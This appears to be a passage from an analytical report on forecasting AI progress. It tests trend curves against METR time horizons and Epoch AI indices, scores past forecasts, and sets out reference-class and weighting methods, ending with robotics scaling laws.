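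Finally, Epoch AI checked whether the ranking depended on a few results. It removed one observation at a time, or a tenth of the record at a time for the daily data, and ranked the curves again. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials joined the set of best curves. With 20 observations, a curve can meet that threshold by beating the winner in a single trial. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

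### Two lines predicted best on three measures

Progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index clearly sped up compared with a single line fitted from 2023 onward. On these three measures, separate lines for reasoning models and models without reasoning gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast.

On the day OpenAI released o1-preview, the lines that Epoch AI published in September were at 137.3 points for reasoning models and 132.6 for other models. The difference, a rough measure of the jump, is nearly five points, which corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon.

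The two-line model is less useful for forecasting than its success may suggest. Before September 2024, a forecaster had no reasoning models to fit and could not have known that a second line was about to start. The model also cannot predict when a third line might begin, so it predicts well only while developers keep improving AI in the way they have since the last break.

The cause and date of the break are also uncertain. Over the same few months, developers began to use more computation per answer and more reinforcement learning, so the split between reasoning and non-reasoning models may reflect several changes. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put the break in April 2024 for the ECI, with progress 90% faster afterwards, and in October 2024 for METR's horizons, with progress 40% faster.

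On WeirdML, a single line predicted results best, and progress showed no sign of accelerating. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no external tools, conditions that developers have not trained them for. But the data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a modest change.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* converts the same benchmark into human task lengths and finds a doubling time of about five months. The horizon rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to 1.9 hours for Claude 3.5 Sonnet a year later, doubling every 5.3 months. It jumped to 6.2 hours with o1-preview in September 2024, then doubled every 6.5 months to reach 37.7 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. On these figures, reasoning raised ability without speeding up later improvement, but the estimates are uncertain. GPT-4's 95%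 confidence interval alone runs from four to 51 minutes.

The exception matters because the measures that accelerated mostly test programming and mathematics. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers a computer can't easily check.

### Why the faster curves are hard to tell apart

Several of the curves that bend upward predicted almost as well as the two lines, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. An invented example shows why. Suppose that an index stands at 126 at first, 136 after 18 months and 158 after 36 months. A quadratic, an exponential and a hyperbola can all pass exactly through these three points:

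| Curve | 9 months | 27 months | 42 months | 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 129.5 | 145.5 | 168 | 206 |
| Exponential | 130.0 | 144.9 | 170 | 233 |
| Hyperbola | 130.2 | 144.5 | 173 | 393 |

The curves stay within about one point of one another for the first 36 months and are within five points at month 42. That gap is smaller than the uncertainty in a single real score, such as Claude Fable 5's, which has a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8. By month 60, the highest forecast is nearly 190 points above the lowest, and at month 66 the hyperbola becomes infinite. A six-month test can show that some upward bend improves predictions, but it can't show which bend to use for forecasts several years ahead.

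### A worked test on six models

A small version of the expanding-window test needs only six time horizons, all from METR's January 2026 update. They are 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 5 minutes for GPT-4o (May 2024), 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), 121 minutes for o3 (April 2025), 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025).

The test compares a straight line with a quadratic, both fitted by least squares to the logarithm of the horizon. The first round fits each curve to three models and predicts the fourth model's horizon, and each later round adds one more model to the fit.

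| Models used | Model predicted | Measured horizon | Line | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three | o3 | 121 minutes | 43 minutes | 113 minutes |
| First four | GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 118 minutes | 602 minutes |
| First five | Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 257 minutes | 1,198 minutes |

Over all three rounds, the line predicts better than the quadratic, with a typical error (root mean square) of 1.0 doublings against 1.4. The quadratic is better only in the first round, where it passes exactly through all three known points and predicts o3 almost perfectly. In the next two rounds, it is too high by 1.5 and 1.9 doublings, while the line is too low by 0.9 and 0.3.

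In the last round, the quadratic fits the five known models better than the line does, with a sixth of the total squared error, but its forecast for the sixth model is much worse. Extended to 20 November 2026, the same line gives 26 hours and the same quadratic gives 7,800 hours, or almost four working years. METR's measurement at that date was about 40 hours.

Leaving out GPT-4o lowers the quadratic's forecast for Opus 4.5 from 20 hours to 9, but raises the line's forecast only from 4.3 hours to 4.9. However, the line's forecasts were too low in every round, and its doubling time fell from 6.1 months in the first round to 4.6 in the last as newer models made it steeper. Growth sped up over this period, but by much less than the quadratic implied.

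### Dated forecasts and their outcomes

A prediction published before the result is known can't have been fitted to it. The next table compares several such predictions with later measurements. All but the *AI 2027* figure are 50% horizons.

| Forecast | Prediction | Measurement | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's original trend, spring 2025 | 13 hours in November 2026 | about 40 hours | 3 times too low |
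| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 80% horizon of 4 hours at the end of 2025 | probably not much over 1 hour | about 3 times too high, or more |
| Fast-progress scenario for 2025 | 8 hours by August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 3.5 times too high |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours at the end of 2026 | about 40 hours in November | 1.7 times too low so far |
| Cotra, March 2026 | over 100 hours at the end of 2026 | about 40 hours in November | at least 2.5 times too high so far |

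Greenblatt described the fast-progress scenario. He thought there were reasonably compelling arguments for it but did not present it as his central forecast. The scenario assumed that developers would quickly scale up reinforcement learning and get much larger training runs to work well. They scaled up both, but without a very large jump in ability.

A commenter on tdo's thread read the *AI 2027* figure off the scenario's superexponential curve in August 2025. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes at the time, so reaching four hours by December would have required a nearly tenfold increase. Another commenter noted that the scenario had predicted a best score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August, but the actual best was about 75%.

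Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reached a similar conclusion about their own scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, although most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. Their estimate rose to about 75% in July 2026, after more data came in.

By November, the scenario was too slow on at least one measure. Lifland and colleagues estimated that the speed-up from AI doing AI research was five months ahead of it. The scenario was still too fast on ordinary work. Naam calculates that its 80% horizons were 111 times longer than those OpenAI measured on its own research tasks and 114 times longer than Google's.

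Cotra's January forecast ranged from 15 hours at the 20th percentile to 40 hours at the 80th, and the November result was already at the upper end of that range. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be about 52 hours at the end of December. Her January forecast would then be too low by a factor of about two, and her other forecast of 100 hours would be too high by about the same factor.

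The growth rate behind the March forecast was nearly right, but its starting point was probably too high. Going from 12 hours in early February to 100 hours at the end of December requires a doubling every three and a half months, almost exactly the pace METR reported in November. Starting from Barry's corrected figure of five hours and 20 minutes for Opus 4.6, the same growth gives about 44 hours at the end of the year.

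METR's January update also makes it possible to test different growth rates against the November result. Starting from 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, the three doubling times give these forecasts for 20 November 2026:

| Models used to estimate the rate | Doubling time | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 36 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 90 hours |

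The rate since 2023 comes closest to the roughly 40 hours that Faisal reports from the November update. The steeper rate, which mostly reflects reasoning models, overshot by about as much as the long-run rate undershot. Both misses are slightly smaller than the 2.3-fold systematic error that ErnestScribbler considers possible in the human times, and this is only one result, on a new set of tasks. The result is stronger evidence against forecasts far outside this range, such as the S-curve with a ceiling of a few hours.

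The latest ECI result was above the straight line. Epoch AI's September line for reasoning models, fitted to records up to June 2026, gives about 168 points for mid-November, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which is at the top of that interval and which the line reaches about five months later. Cotra's January forecasts of a 169-point record by the end of the year were also too low.

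One high score doesn't show that the trend has changed. By mid-August the trend line had risen to 164.5 points, but no model had beaten Claude Fable 5's 162.5 since 9 June. Someone following these scores could therefore have inferred a slowdown in August and an acceleration in November.

Forecasters who study these trends full-time have also had to revise their estimates repeatedly. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) that AI coding had advanced faster than they expected over the previous three to five months. They had estimated that the horizon was doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo lowered this to four months and Lifland to 4.5, both still longer than METR's November figure.

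By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead were looking for alternatives to the time horizon. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explained that disagreement over how superexponential the horizon trend should be could lead to "vastly different predictions". They prefer to measure how much AI speeds up software engineers. They subtract one from the speed-up and estimate how quickly the remainder doubles, so going from 1.5 times to twice the normal speed counts as one doubling. This avoids infinite horizons, but the forecaster still has to choose a growth rate and decide how large a speed-up would amount to full automation.

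Most people who did not build such models expected too little progress. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected too little, as did Todd himself. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. A reader who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well.

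## How to choose a reference class for a new domain

Those forecasts all extended several years of data. In a domain where researchers have only just begun to measure AI, there is little data to extend, so the forecast depends mostly on which reference class the forecaster chooses.

Choosing a reference class is difficult because one case belongs to many classes, which philosophers call the reference class problem. A self-driving car is an AI system, a road vehicle and a machine that can kill people, and these classes have improved at very different rates. Even a narrow class can mislead. Computers became superhuman at the three most popular competitive games over about twenty years: chess in 1997, Go in 2016 and poker between 2017 and 2019, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*

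### The inside view and the outside view

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished two ways to forecast. A forecaster who takes the inside view studies the case itself, such as the steps that remain and the obstacles to each. One who takes the outside view asks how similar cases turned out. Kahneman's standard example was a team he belonged to that was writing a school curriculum on decision-making. Its members expected to finish in about two years, but they took eight. After they made their estimate, one of them had recalled that about 40% of comparable teams never finished and that the rest took seven to ten years.

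Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the outside view into a formal method. Planners collect past projects of the same kind, measure how far costs exceeded the forecasts, and add a matching margin to their own estimate. The records of finished projects include delays that nobody foresaw at the planning stage.

Flyvbjerg's figures also illustrate the reference class problem. In 2002 he and his colleagues reported average cost overruns of 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. The planner of an underground railway could reasonably raise the cost estimate by 45%, by 34%, or by 28%, the average for all 258 projects in the study.

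Critics of the outside view object that people choose the reference class that supports what they already believe. Someone who expects slow progress can compare AI with nuclear power, and someone who expects fast progress can compare it with computer chips. A sensible class can also be wrong for an unusual case. Superforecasters usually start from the record of similar cases, but Todd found that they underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts did.

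A forecaster can limit this problem by choosing the reference class with a rule that doesn't refer to how fast the domains in it progressed. A good rule would select domains that share with the new one whatever makes progress fast or slow, so the forecaster needs some idea of why rates differ.

### METR's comparison of nine benchmarks

For a new use of AI, the closest reference class is other uses of AI. In July 2025, METR estimated time horizons on nine existing benchmarks. Many of them have only an overall published score for each model, which isn't enough to estimate both the horizon and the slope of METR's usual curve. METR therefore assumed the average slope from its own tasks, at which the odds of failure rise by a factor of 1.8 each time the task length doubles. It then searched for the horizon at which the predicted score matched the actual one, allowing for lucky guesses on multiple-choice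 questions.

The result depends heavily on the assumed slope. The table shows the horizon this method gives with METR's slope and with one twice as steep, for a hypothetical benchmark with equal numbers of tasks that take people 5, 20 and 80 minutes.

| Overall score | Horizon with METR's slope | Horizon with a slope twice as steep |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 66 minutes | 49 minutes |
| 90% | 380 minutes | 144 minutes |

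The same rise in the score implies two and a half doublings of the horizon with METR's slope, but only about one and a half with the steeper one. METR had this problem with LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems whose real slope is much steeper than the assumed one, so the method exaggerated growth. The method worked better on METR's own tasks, where it gave horizons within a factor of two of the usual ones, and mostly within 25%.

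AI time horizons for mathematics contests, science questions and programming were about 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer or web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, so they were about two years behind. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

The slowest was Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving, whose horizon doubled about every 20 months. METR counted an hour of driving without the driver taking over as success on a one-hour task, and used Tesla owners' reports of the average distance between takeovers. If failures occur at a constant rate, the 50% horizon is ln 2, or 0.69, times the average time between them. The 20-month doubling time may not represent self-driving in general. METR thinks Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is probably far ahead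 of Tesla, but Waymo doesn't publish the data needed to check.

Time horizons made little sense for questions about videos. Models did almost as well on long videos as on short ones, probably because a question about an hour of video needs no more reasoning steps than a question about a minute of video.

The nine benchmarks probably overrepresent domains where AI improves quickly. METR notes that researchers may choose domains where they expect progress soon, and that benchmark tasks are cheap to run and score, which makes it easy to train models on them. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend mostly on skills that none of the benchmarks cover. Computer use was the only domain with very short time horizons, so the comparison can't show whether AI usually catches up in domains where it is weak.

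*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) warns against placing every domain on one ladder, with computer use two years behind software and other domains further down. Domains differ in their inputs, their outputs and how people can verify the results, so they don't form a strict order of difficulty.

### Newer measurements outside software

In cybersecurity, progress has been about as fast as in software. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in November 2025 that horizons were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Lyptus Research separately found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling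 every six months, safety researchers find*. These four estimates differ by up to a factor of two, largely because they cover different periods.

Physical tasks are much further behind. In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes.

The broadest new measurement covers office work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge the output of 41 language models on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based job task. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the success rate of frontier models on tasks that take people an hour and a half rose from 60% to 70%. The length of task that models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than most estimates for software, but the failure rate took 2.2 to 2.8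 years to halve.

Both figures describe the same improvement. Success on these tasks hardly depended on their length. Making a task ten times longer lowered the log-odds of success by only 0.27, so doubling its length lowered them by 0.08 (0.27·log₁₀ 2). A model could therefore double its horizon by raising its success rate from 60% to 62%.

Mertens and colleagues refitted METR's original data and found a slope of 1.08, four times as steep. At that slope, the same yearly gain in the odds would double the horizon only about every 11 months. Doubling times in two domains are therefore comparable only if the slopes are similar. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by changes in the success rate.

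The sample also favours AI. It includes only tasks for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time, and the models received all the information they needed. Models succeeded on 69% of tasks from installation, maintenance and repair jobs, but these tasks covered only the parts of those jobs that involve text.

Driving shows how much a short record can change in a year. In July 2025, a website that collects Tesla owners' reports showed about 340 miles between critical interventions, according to Fortune (2025). By June 2026 the figure was about 1,950 miles, and Roth, in *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, estimated a doubling time of just under a year, compared with METR's estimate of 20 months. Roth's estimate uses only six data points, all from volunteers. One version of the software briefly scored 9,300 city miles because only a few people had driven with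 it. Roth's 90% prediction interval widens to a factor of roughly 100 by 2032.

### Why some technologies improve faster than others

One explanation is that some designs are harder to change piece by piece. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) models a technology as a set of components, each with its own cost. To attempt an improvement, an inventor picks a component at random and draws new costs for it and every component that depends on it. The inventor keeps the change only if the total cost of that group falls.

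In the simplest case, a component affects only itself, and its new cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the current cost is c, a new draw is better with probability c and then saves c/2 on average. The average saving per attempt is:

c·(c/2) = c²/2

Improvements become rarer and smaller as cost falls, so cost ends up inversely proportional to the number of attempts, which is a power law like Wright's.

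If each change affects d components, all d new costs together have to be lower than the old total, and the chance of that shrinks in proportion to c^d. Once costs have fallen to a tenth of their original level, the chance of success per attempt is a tenth of what it was when d is 1, but a thousandth when d is 3. In the long run:

cost ∝ (number of attempts)^(-1/(γ·d))

Here γ measures how hard it is to find a better version of a single component. The next table sets γ to 1.

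| Components affected by each change (d) | Fall in cost per doubling of attempts | Attempts needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 times as many |
| 3 | 21% | 8 times as many |
| 10 | 7% | about 1,000 times as many |

The number of components in a technology doesn't affect its long-run rate of improvement. A technology with thousands of components can improve quickly if engineers can change each one separately.

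In real designs, some components have more connections than others. A component's cost can fall whenever an inventor changes any group that includes it, so its rate of improvement depends on the smallest such group. The component whose smallest group is largest improves most slowly, so it eventually accounts for most of the total cost and determines how fast the whole technology improves. Progress comes in rare, large steps when there is only one such bottleneck, but the trend looks smoother when there are several because their steps average out.

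McNerney and colleagues proposed testing this with the charts engineers use to record which parts of a design depend on each other, but they did not run the test. The test would be difficult because nobody can measure γ directly. The model also assumes that inventors try changes at random and never alter the overall design, although good engineers do better than that. The model is therefore more useful for deciding where to look for a bottleneck than for calculating a rate of improvement.

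The yearly fall in cost depends on how quickly attempts accumulate, just as it depends on how quickly production accumulates in Wright's law. When d is 3, cost falls by 54% in a year if the cumulative number of attempts grows tenfold, but by only 6% if it grows by 20%. Software developers can multiply their attempts by buying more computation, but in a physically constrained domain, attempts accumulate only as fast as people can build machines and run experiments.

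*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) sorts nearly all US patents into 1,757 technologies. It predicts how fast each technology improves based on how central its patents are in the citation network, using a formula calibrated on 30 technologies with measured rates. The average predicted rate is 19% a year.

MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* reports that the final version of the study gave improvement rates from 2% a year for mechanical hair and wrinkle removal to 216% a year for one kind of information-exchange software. More than 80% of the technologies improved by less than 25% a year, and nearly all of those that improved faster than computer chips were based on software and algorithms. The number of patents in a field was not a strong indicator of how fast it improved.

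These predictions give a forecaster a starting rate for almost any technology, but most of them are hard to check. The 30 measured technologies account for less than 15% of patents. In software, where the predicted rates are highest, researchers have rarely measured performance over long periods.

The average is also a poor guide to AI. In METR's original trend, horizons double every 207 days, which means they grow about 240% a year, faster than any of the 1,757 predictions. Task length isn't directly comparable to the performance measures behind those predictions, but a forecaster who treated AI as a typical technology would have expected far too little progress.

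### How often long trends break

A trend borrowed from another technology may also break. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), a study for the research group AI Impacts, looked for sudden jumps in 37 technological trends and measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Ten events clearly equaled more than 100 years of progress, and five more equaled between ten and 100. Another 48 departed from a trend by at least ten years, but the earlier trends were too unclear for the jumps to be remarkable.

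Nuclear weapons were one of the clearest cases of a sudden break from a technology trend. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

Forecasters could have predicted some of the jumps by tracking a different quantity. In 1919, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was about four times as fast as the fastest passenger ship. Planes had been getting faster for years, but none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles required. When their range reached that distance, years of progress in speed appeared all at once in the record of Atlantic crossings.

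Whether an event counts as a jump can depend on which curve we assume the earlier trend followed. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing linearly or exponentially. Warships had been growing more like a hyperbola, and on that curve the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early. The hyperbola also implied that ships would become infinitely large around the late 1860s, but nobody built a ship larger than the Great Eastern for roughly forty years.

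Grace's survey can't show how common discontinuities are, because AI Impacts started from technologies that people already suspected of having one. *A prior for technological discontinuities* tried to avoid this by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. The author judged that 12 of them (24%) had a big discontinuity, and guessed that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which gives 8%. The share was 32% in AI Impacts' own sample, and three out of seven (43%) among the technologies that both projects considered promising cases. The estimated frequency of discontinuities therefore also depends on the choice of reference class.

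Grace's scale also makes jumps in a fast trend look small. If horizons double every 3.6 months, ten years of progress is 33 doublings, or a factor of about ten billion. So AI horizons could become 100 times longer overnight without counting as even a moderate jump. Changes in the growth rate are probably a bigger risk to an AI forecast than historic jumps, and several of Grace's jumps started a faster trend. For example, after the surprising discovery of a new family of superconductors in 1986, the highest known temperature for superconductivity rose from about 30 to 125 kelvin within two years.

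### A procedure for a new domain

The first step is to name the quantity, its unit, and the level that would matter. For driving, the quantity could be the average distance between serious interventions, which can have a doubling time, unlike "AI gets good at driving." If the quantity is a time horizon, the forecaster should check whether longer tasks are harder for AI, and by how much. If they aren't harder, the success rate on a fixed set of tasks is a better choice.

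Next, the forecaster looks for the essential step that is improving most slowly. Suppose a product costs $100, of which $90 is computation that gets 40% cheaper every year and $10 is laboratory work that gets 2% cheaper. After five years the product costs $16, a fall of about 31% a year. Extending that trend gives $2.60 after ten years, but the actual cost would be $8.70, nearly all of it laboratory work. By then the total is falling by only about 4% a year.

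The slowest step may not be the one that seems hardest. On OSWorld, one of the computer-use benchmarks in METR's comparison, more than 75% of sampled failures involved inaccurate mouse clicks, often after the model had planned the task correctly. If clicking is the slowest step, the relevant class is systems that locate objects in images rather than systems that reason. METR doubts that inaccurate clicking fully explains the models' weakness, since they also did poorly on WebArena, where they could read a web page's underlying structure as text.

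A reference class should share the new domain's slowest step. If progress depends on experiments with living patients, other technologies that needed such experiments are a better guide than other software. The forecaster should list the technologies in each class, including those that stalled or failed, before looking up their rates of progress. If two classes both seem reasonable, making a forecast from each is better than dropping one.

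### Weighting a short record against the class

The domain's own record is more relevant than the class average, but it may be too short to trust. A standard statistical formula, which insurers use to set premiums for customers with short histories, combines the two:

forecast rate = w·m + (1 - w)·M

w = N / (N + K²/S²)

In these formulas, m is the domain's average yearly improvement, N is the number of yearly changes in its record (not the number of AI models, whose results aren't independent), and K is how much those changes typically differ from their average. M is the average rate in the reference class, and S is how much the true rates of its members differ from one another. The weight on the domain's own record, w, is higher when the record is longer or steadier, or when the rates in the class vary more.

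All the rates have to be logarithmic, such as doublings per year. Suppose that a new kind of robot has improved by one doubling a year for four years, with a K of 0.6. Technologies in its class average half a doubling a year, with an S of 0.3. Then K²/S² is 4, so w is 4/(4 + 4), or 0.5, and the forecast rate is:

0.5·1 + 0.5·0.5 = 0.75 doublings a year

The next table shows how the forecast would change if the robot had a longer or shorter record with the same average.

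| Yearly changes in the record | Weight on the record | Forecast rate, doublings a year | Improvement in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 6 times |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 8 times |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 13 times |
| 12 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 21 times |
| 36 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 27 times |

The formula also shows how much a disagreement about the class matters. If another forecaster prefers a class that averages 1.5 doublings a year with the same spread, the robot's forecast rate rises from 0.75 to 1.25. Half of the difference between the two classes carries over into the forecast with four yearly changes, but only a quarter does with 12. Forecasts from people who disagree about the class should therefore converge as data accumulate.

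Sometimes the record shows that the class is wrong. If the class is right, m and M should usually differ by less than 2√(S² + K²/N). For the robot, that limit is 0.85 doublings a year and the difference is 0.5, so the class is plausible. A much larger difference, like the one between AI time horizons and the average technology, is a reason to find another class instead of averaging the two rates.

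The last step is to calculate a range and widen it. If yearly shocks are independent, the expected squared error after τ years is:

K²·τ + τ²·(1 - w)·S²

This has the same form as Farmer and Lafond's formula, with one term for future shocks and one for uncertainty about the rate. For the robot, the squared error after five years is 2.9, so one standard deviation is 1.7 doublings. A range of one standard deviation either side of the forecast runs from a 4-fold to a 44-fold improvement. Doubling the squared error, to match what Farmer and Lafond found in real data, widens the range to between 2.5-fold and about 70-fold. Roughly one outcome in three should still fall outside it.

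That range doesn't include the chance of a historic leap. *A prior for technological discontinuities* puts this at roughly 0.1% a year for a typical technology. For AI, its author guessed a 30% chance that such a leap is possible at all and, if it is, a 2% chance of one each year, or about 3% over five years. Little data supports this guess, but even a chance several times as high would matter less than the choice of class. When the robot has no track record, a class that averages 1.5 doublings a year predicts a 180-fold improvement in five years, while one that averages half a doubling predicts a sixfold one.

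## Robotics: which past technologies to compare it with

A forecast for that hypothetical robot could be about what it can do, what it costs, or how many are made. These can change at very different speeds, as they have for four-legged robots. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) reports that Chinese manufacturers have undercut the American company Boston Dynamics by more than 90%, and that an entry-level model now costs about $1,600. Annual output has grown from a few thousand to roughly 81,000. But buyers mostly want these robots for inspection and security, and we can't use the trend in price or output to predict when a robot will be able to load a dishwasher.

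| Quantity | Possible measure | Where to look for a reference class |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | success rate on unfamiliar objects | AI systems that learn from costly physical data |
| Cost | dollars per robot | experience curves for manufactured hardware |
| Output | robots made per year | industries that faced a sudden rise in demand |

Skill is the hardest of these to forecast. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reviewed the evidence in February and found that robots were already delivering food in several cities and picking items in warehouses with over 99% reliability. No robot could assemble flat-pack furniture, and in the closest demonstration a person did all the screwing. Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, but the main obstacle was transferring skills to new tasks and settings. Most demonstrations used a robot trained on one task in one setting.

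### Scaling laws for robot skill

Scaling laws for language models usually have this form:

L = E + a·N^(-α) + b·D^(-β)

L is the error, N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the amount of training data. E is the error that would remain no matter how large N and D became. Like Wright's law, the formula depends on effort and does not include time.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey from Shanghai AI Laboratory, collects studies that looked for such laws in robotics and related fields:

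| What the researchers varied | Setting | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Places, objects and demonstrations | one task at a time, real robots | success in new places follows a rough power law in the number of places and objects; extra demonstrations in the same places stop helping |
| Types of robot body | walking, about 1,000 computer-generated bodies | adding bodies helps more than adding data on the same ones |
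| Model size, data and computation | imitating actions and predicting scenes | error falls much as it does in language models, but at rates that depend on the task and design |
| Model size, data and computation | 500,000 hours of driving | error follows a power law in computation, and driving improves too |
| Data and tasks in early training | tasks needing dexterity | a new task needs three to five times less data |
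| Data and model size | over 270,000 hours of handling objects | error follows a power law in data, but small models stop improving |
| Precision required | simulated precision tasks | the data needed rises without limit near a certain tolerance |

The most consistent result is that variety in the training data matters more than volume. Guided by this, four people collected enough data in one afternoon to train robots that succeeded about 90% of the time on two tasks in new places.

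The survey also cites a meta-analysis of 327 papers by Sartor and Thompson, who found that robot performance generally follows power laws and improves faster with added resources than language-task performance does. But the meta-analysis averages over very different tasks, and the survey concludes that nobody has established exponents that hold across robots. Lower error also doesn't guarantee better task performance. In one experiment, the version of a model with the lowest error did significantly worse on its tasks than the version that performed best.

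The precision result has the most unusual shape. If P is the tolerance a task allows and c is the finest tolerance the system can reach, the number of demonstrations needed, N, follows:

log N = m/(P - c) + n

Suppose that c is 1 millimetre and that tightening the tolerance from 5 to 3 millimetres takes ten times as many demonstrations. Tightening it from 3 to 2 millimetres then multiplies the number needed by a further 100. A better camera can help more than further data because it lowers c. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) argues that precision and the ability to handle new situations are largely separate, so a robot can improve greatly at one but only a little at the other.

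### Why robot data are scarce

Language models learned from text that people had already written for other purposes. *Teach and Grow* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2026) points out that a record of a robot's actions and their consequences doesn't exist until someone runs a robot or a simulator. Fifty people at 13 institutions spent a year collecting the 76,000 recordings in DROID, a well-known dataset. The roboticist Ken Goldberg estimated in 2025 that the largest datasets recorded from human-operated robots held about a year of experience, whereas a person would need some 100,000 years to get through the text and images used to train vision-language models. The 270,000 hours in the table, which the company Generalist AI reported, come to about 31 years.

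Robot data are also highly correlated. An hour of video at 30 frames a second contains 108,000 frames, but all of them may show the same arm moving the same cup. Meanwhile, the number of situations a robot might face multiplies with each factor that varies. Ten variations each of object position, camera angle, clutter, material and robot body make 100,000 combinations.

Simulation can produce training data much faster than human demonstration. Researchers at Nvidia generated the equivalent of 6,500 hours of human demonstrations in 11 hours. But simulated data have worked best on tasks where success depends on geometry, and friction and contact are harder to simulate. Developers can also run more robots at once, but with diminishing returns. In one experiment, four robots reached 80% success 2.4 times as fast as one.

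Computation is less of a constraint. Epoch AI finds that the largest models for handling objects typically use about 1% as much training computation as frontier models in other fields. A forecaster who extrapolates computation alone could therefore miss what is slowing progress in robotics.

### Four curves tested on larger models

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) tested scaling curves by hindcasting, with computation in place of time. The researchers trained world models, which predict how a scene will change when a robot moves, on recordings from 12 kinds of robot. They fitted four curves to the errors of models with 22 million to two billion parameters, then used the curves to predict the errors of two larger sizes, the largest with eight billion.

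| Curve | Forecast error, real robot (thousandths) | Forecast error, simulated kitchens (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Power law with a changing exponent | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Broken neural scaling law | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Unified neural scaling law | 1.4 | 5.7 |

The formula for the best curve is:

L = E + A·C^(α - γ·ln C)

C is training computation. In an ordinary power law, L - E, the avoidable part of the error, is a straight line on logarithmic axes. Here it bends downward, so the avoidable error shrinks faster as computation grows, but towards a higher floor. With 10²² operations of training, both curves put the error on the real-robot data at about 0.234. The ordinary power law has a floor of 0.182, so the error could still fall by about 0.05. The better curve has a floor of 0.218, which leaves only about 0.02.

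Zholus and colleagues conclude that their models are close to saturation with the current data and training method. But they lowered the floor by using sharper images and by having models practise predicting ten steps ahead, instead of two, in the last stage of training. The saturation is therefore not a limit on robotics, or even on these models.

Error fell smoothly as computation increased, but some skills appeared abruptly. No model could push an object towards a target until training reached about 10²² operations. On a real robot arm, the largest model grasped objects in 67% of trials but picked them up and placed them elsewhere in only 27%.

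### Whether language models will speed robotics up

These laws describe models trained on robot data. If general-purpose language models can control robots, robot skill may partly follow the much faster trends in language models instead.

*How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (Foundation for American Innovation, August 2026) argues that frontier models could speed up robotics. They might control robots themselves or help researchers train better robot models, for example by building realistic simulations. If so, scaling laws based on current methods would underestimate progress. The article also acknowledges that robots may simply need more physical data, and that coding agents had not yet dramatically sped up robotics.

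Tests published in July supported both sides. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie et al., 2026), language models directed a simulated robot arm move by move on kitchen tasks from the LIBERO benchmark and completed between 0% and 5.5% of them. None could get a fallen humanoid to stand up. The models did much better when supervising a pretrained controller, although the controller usually did better still alone.

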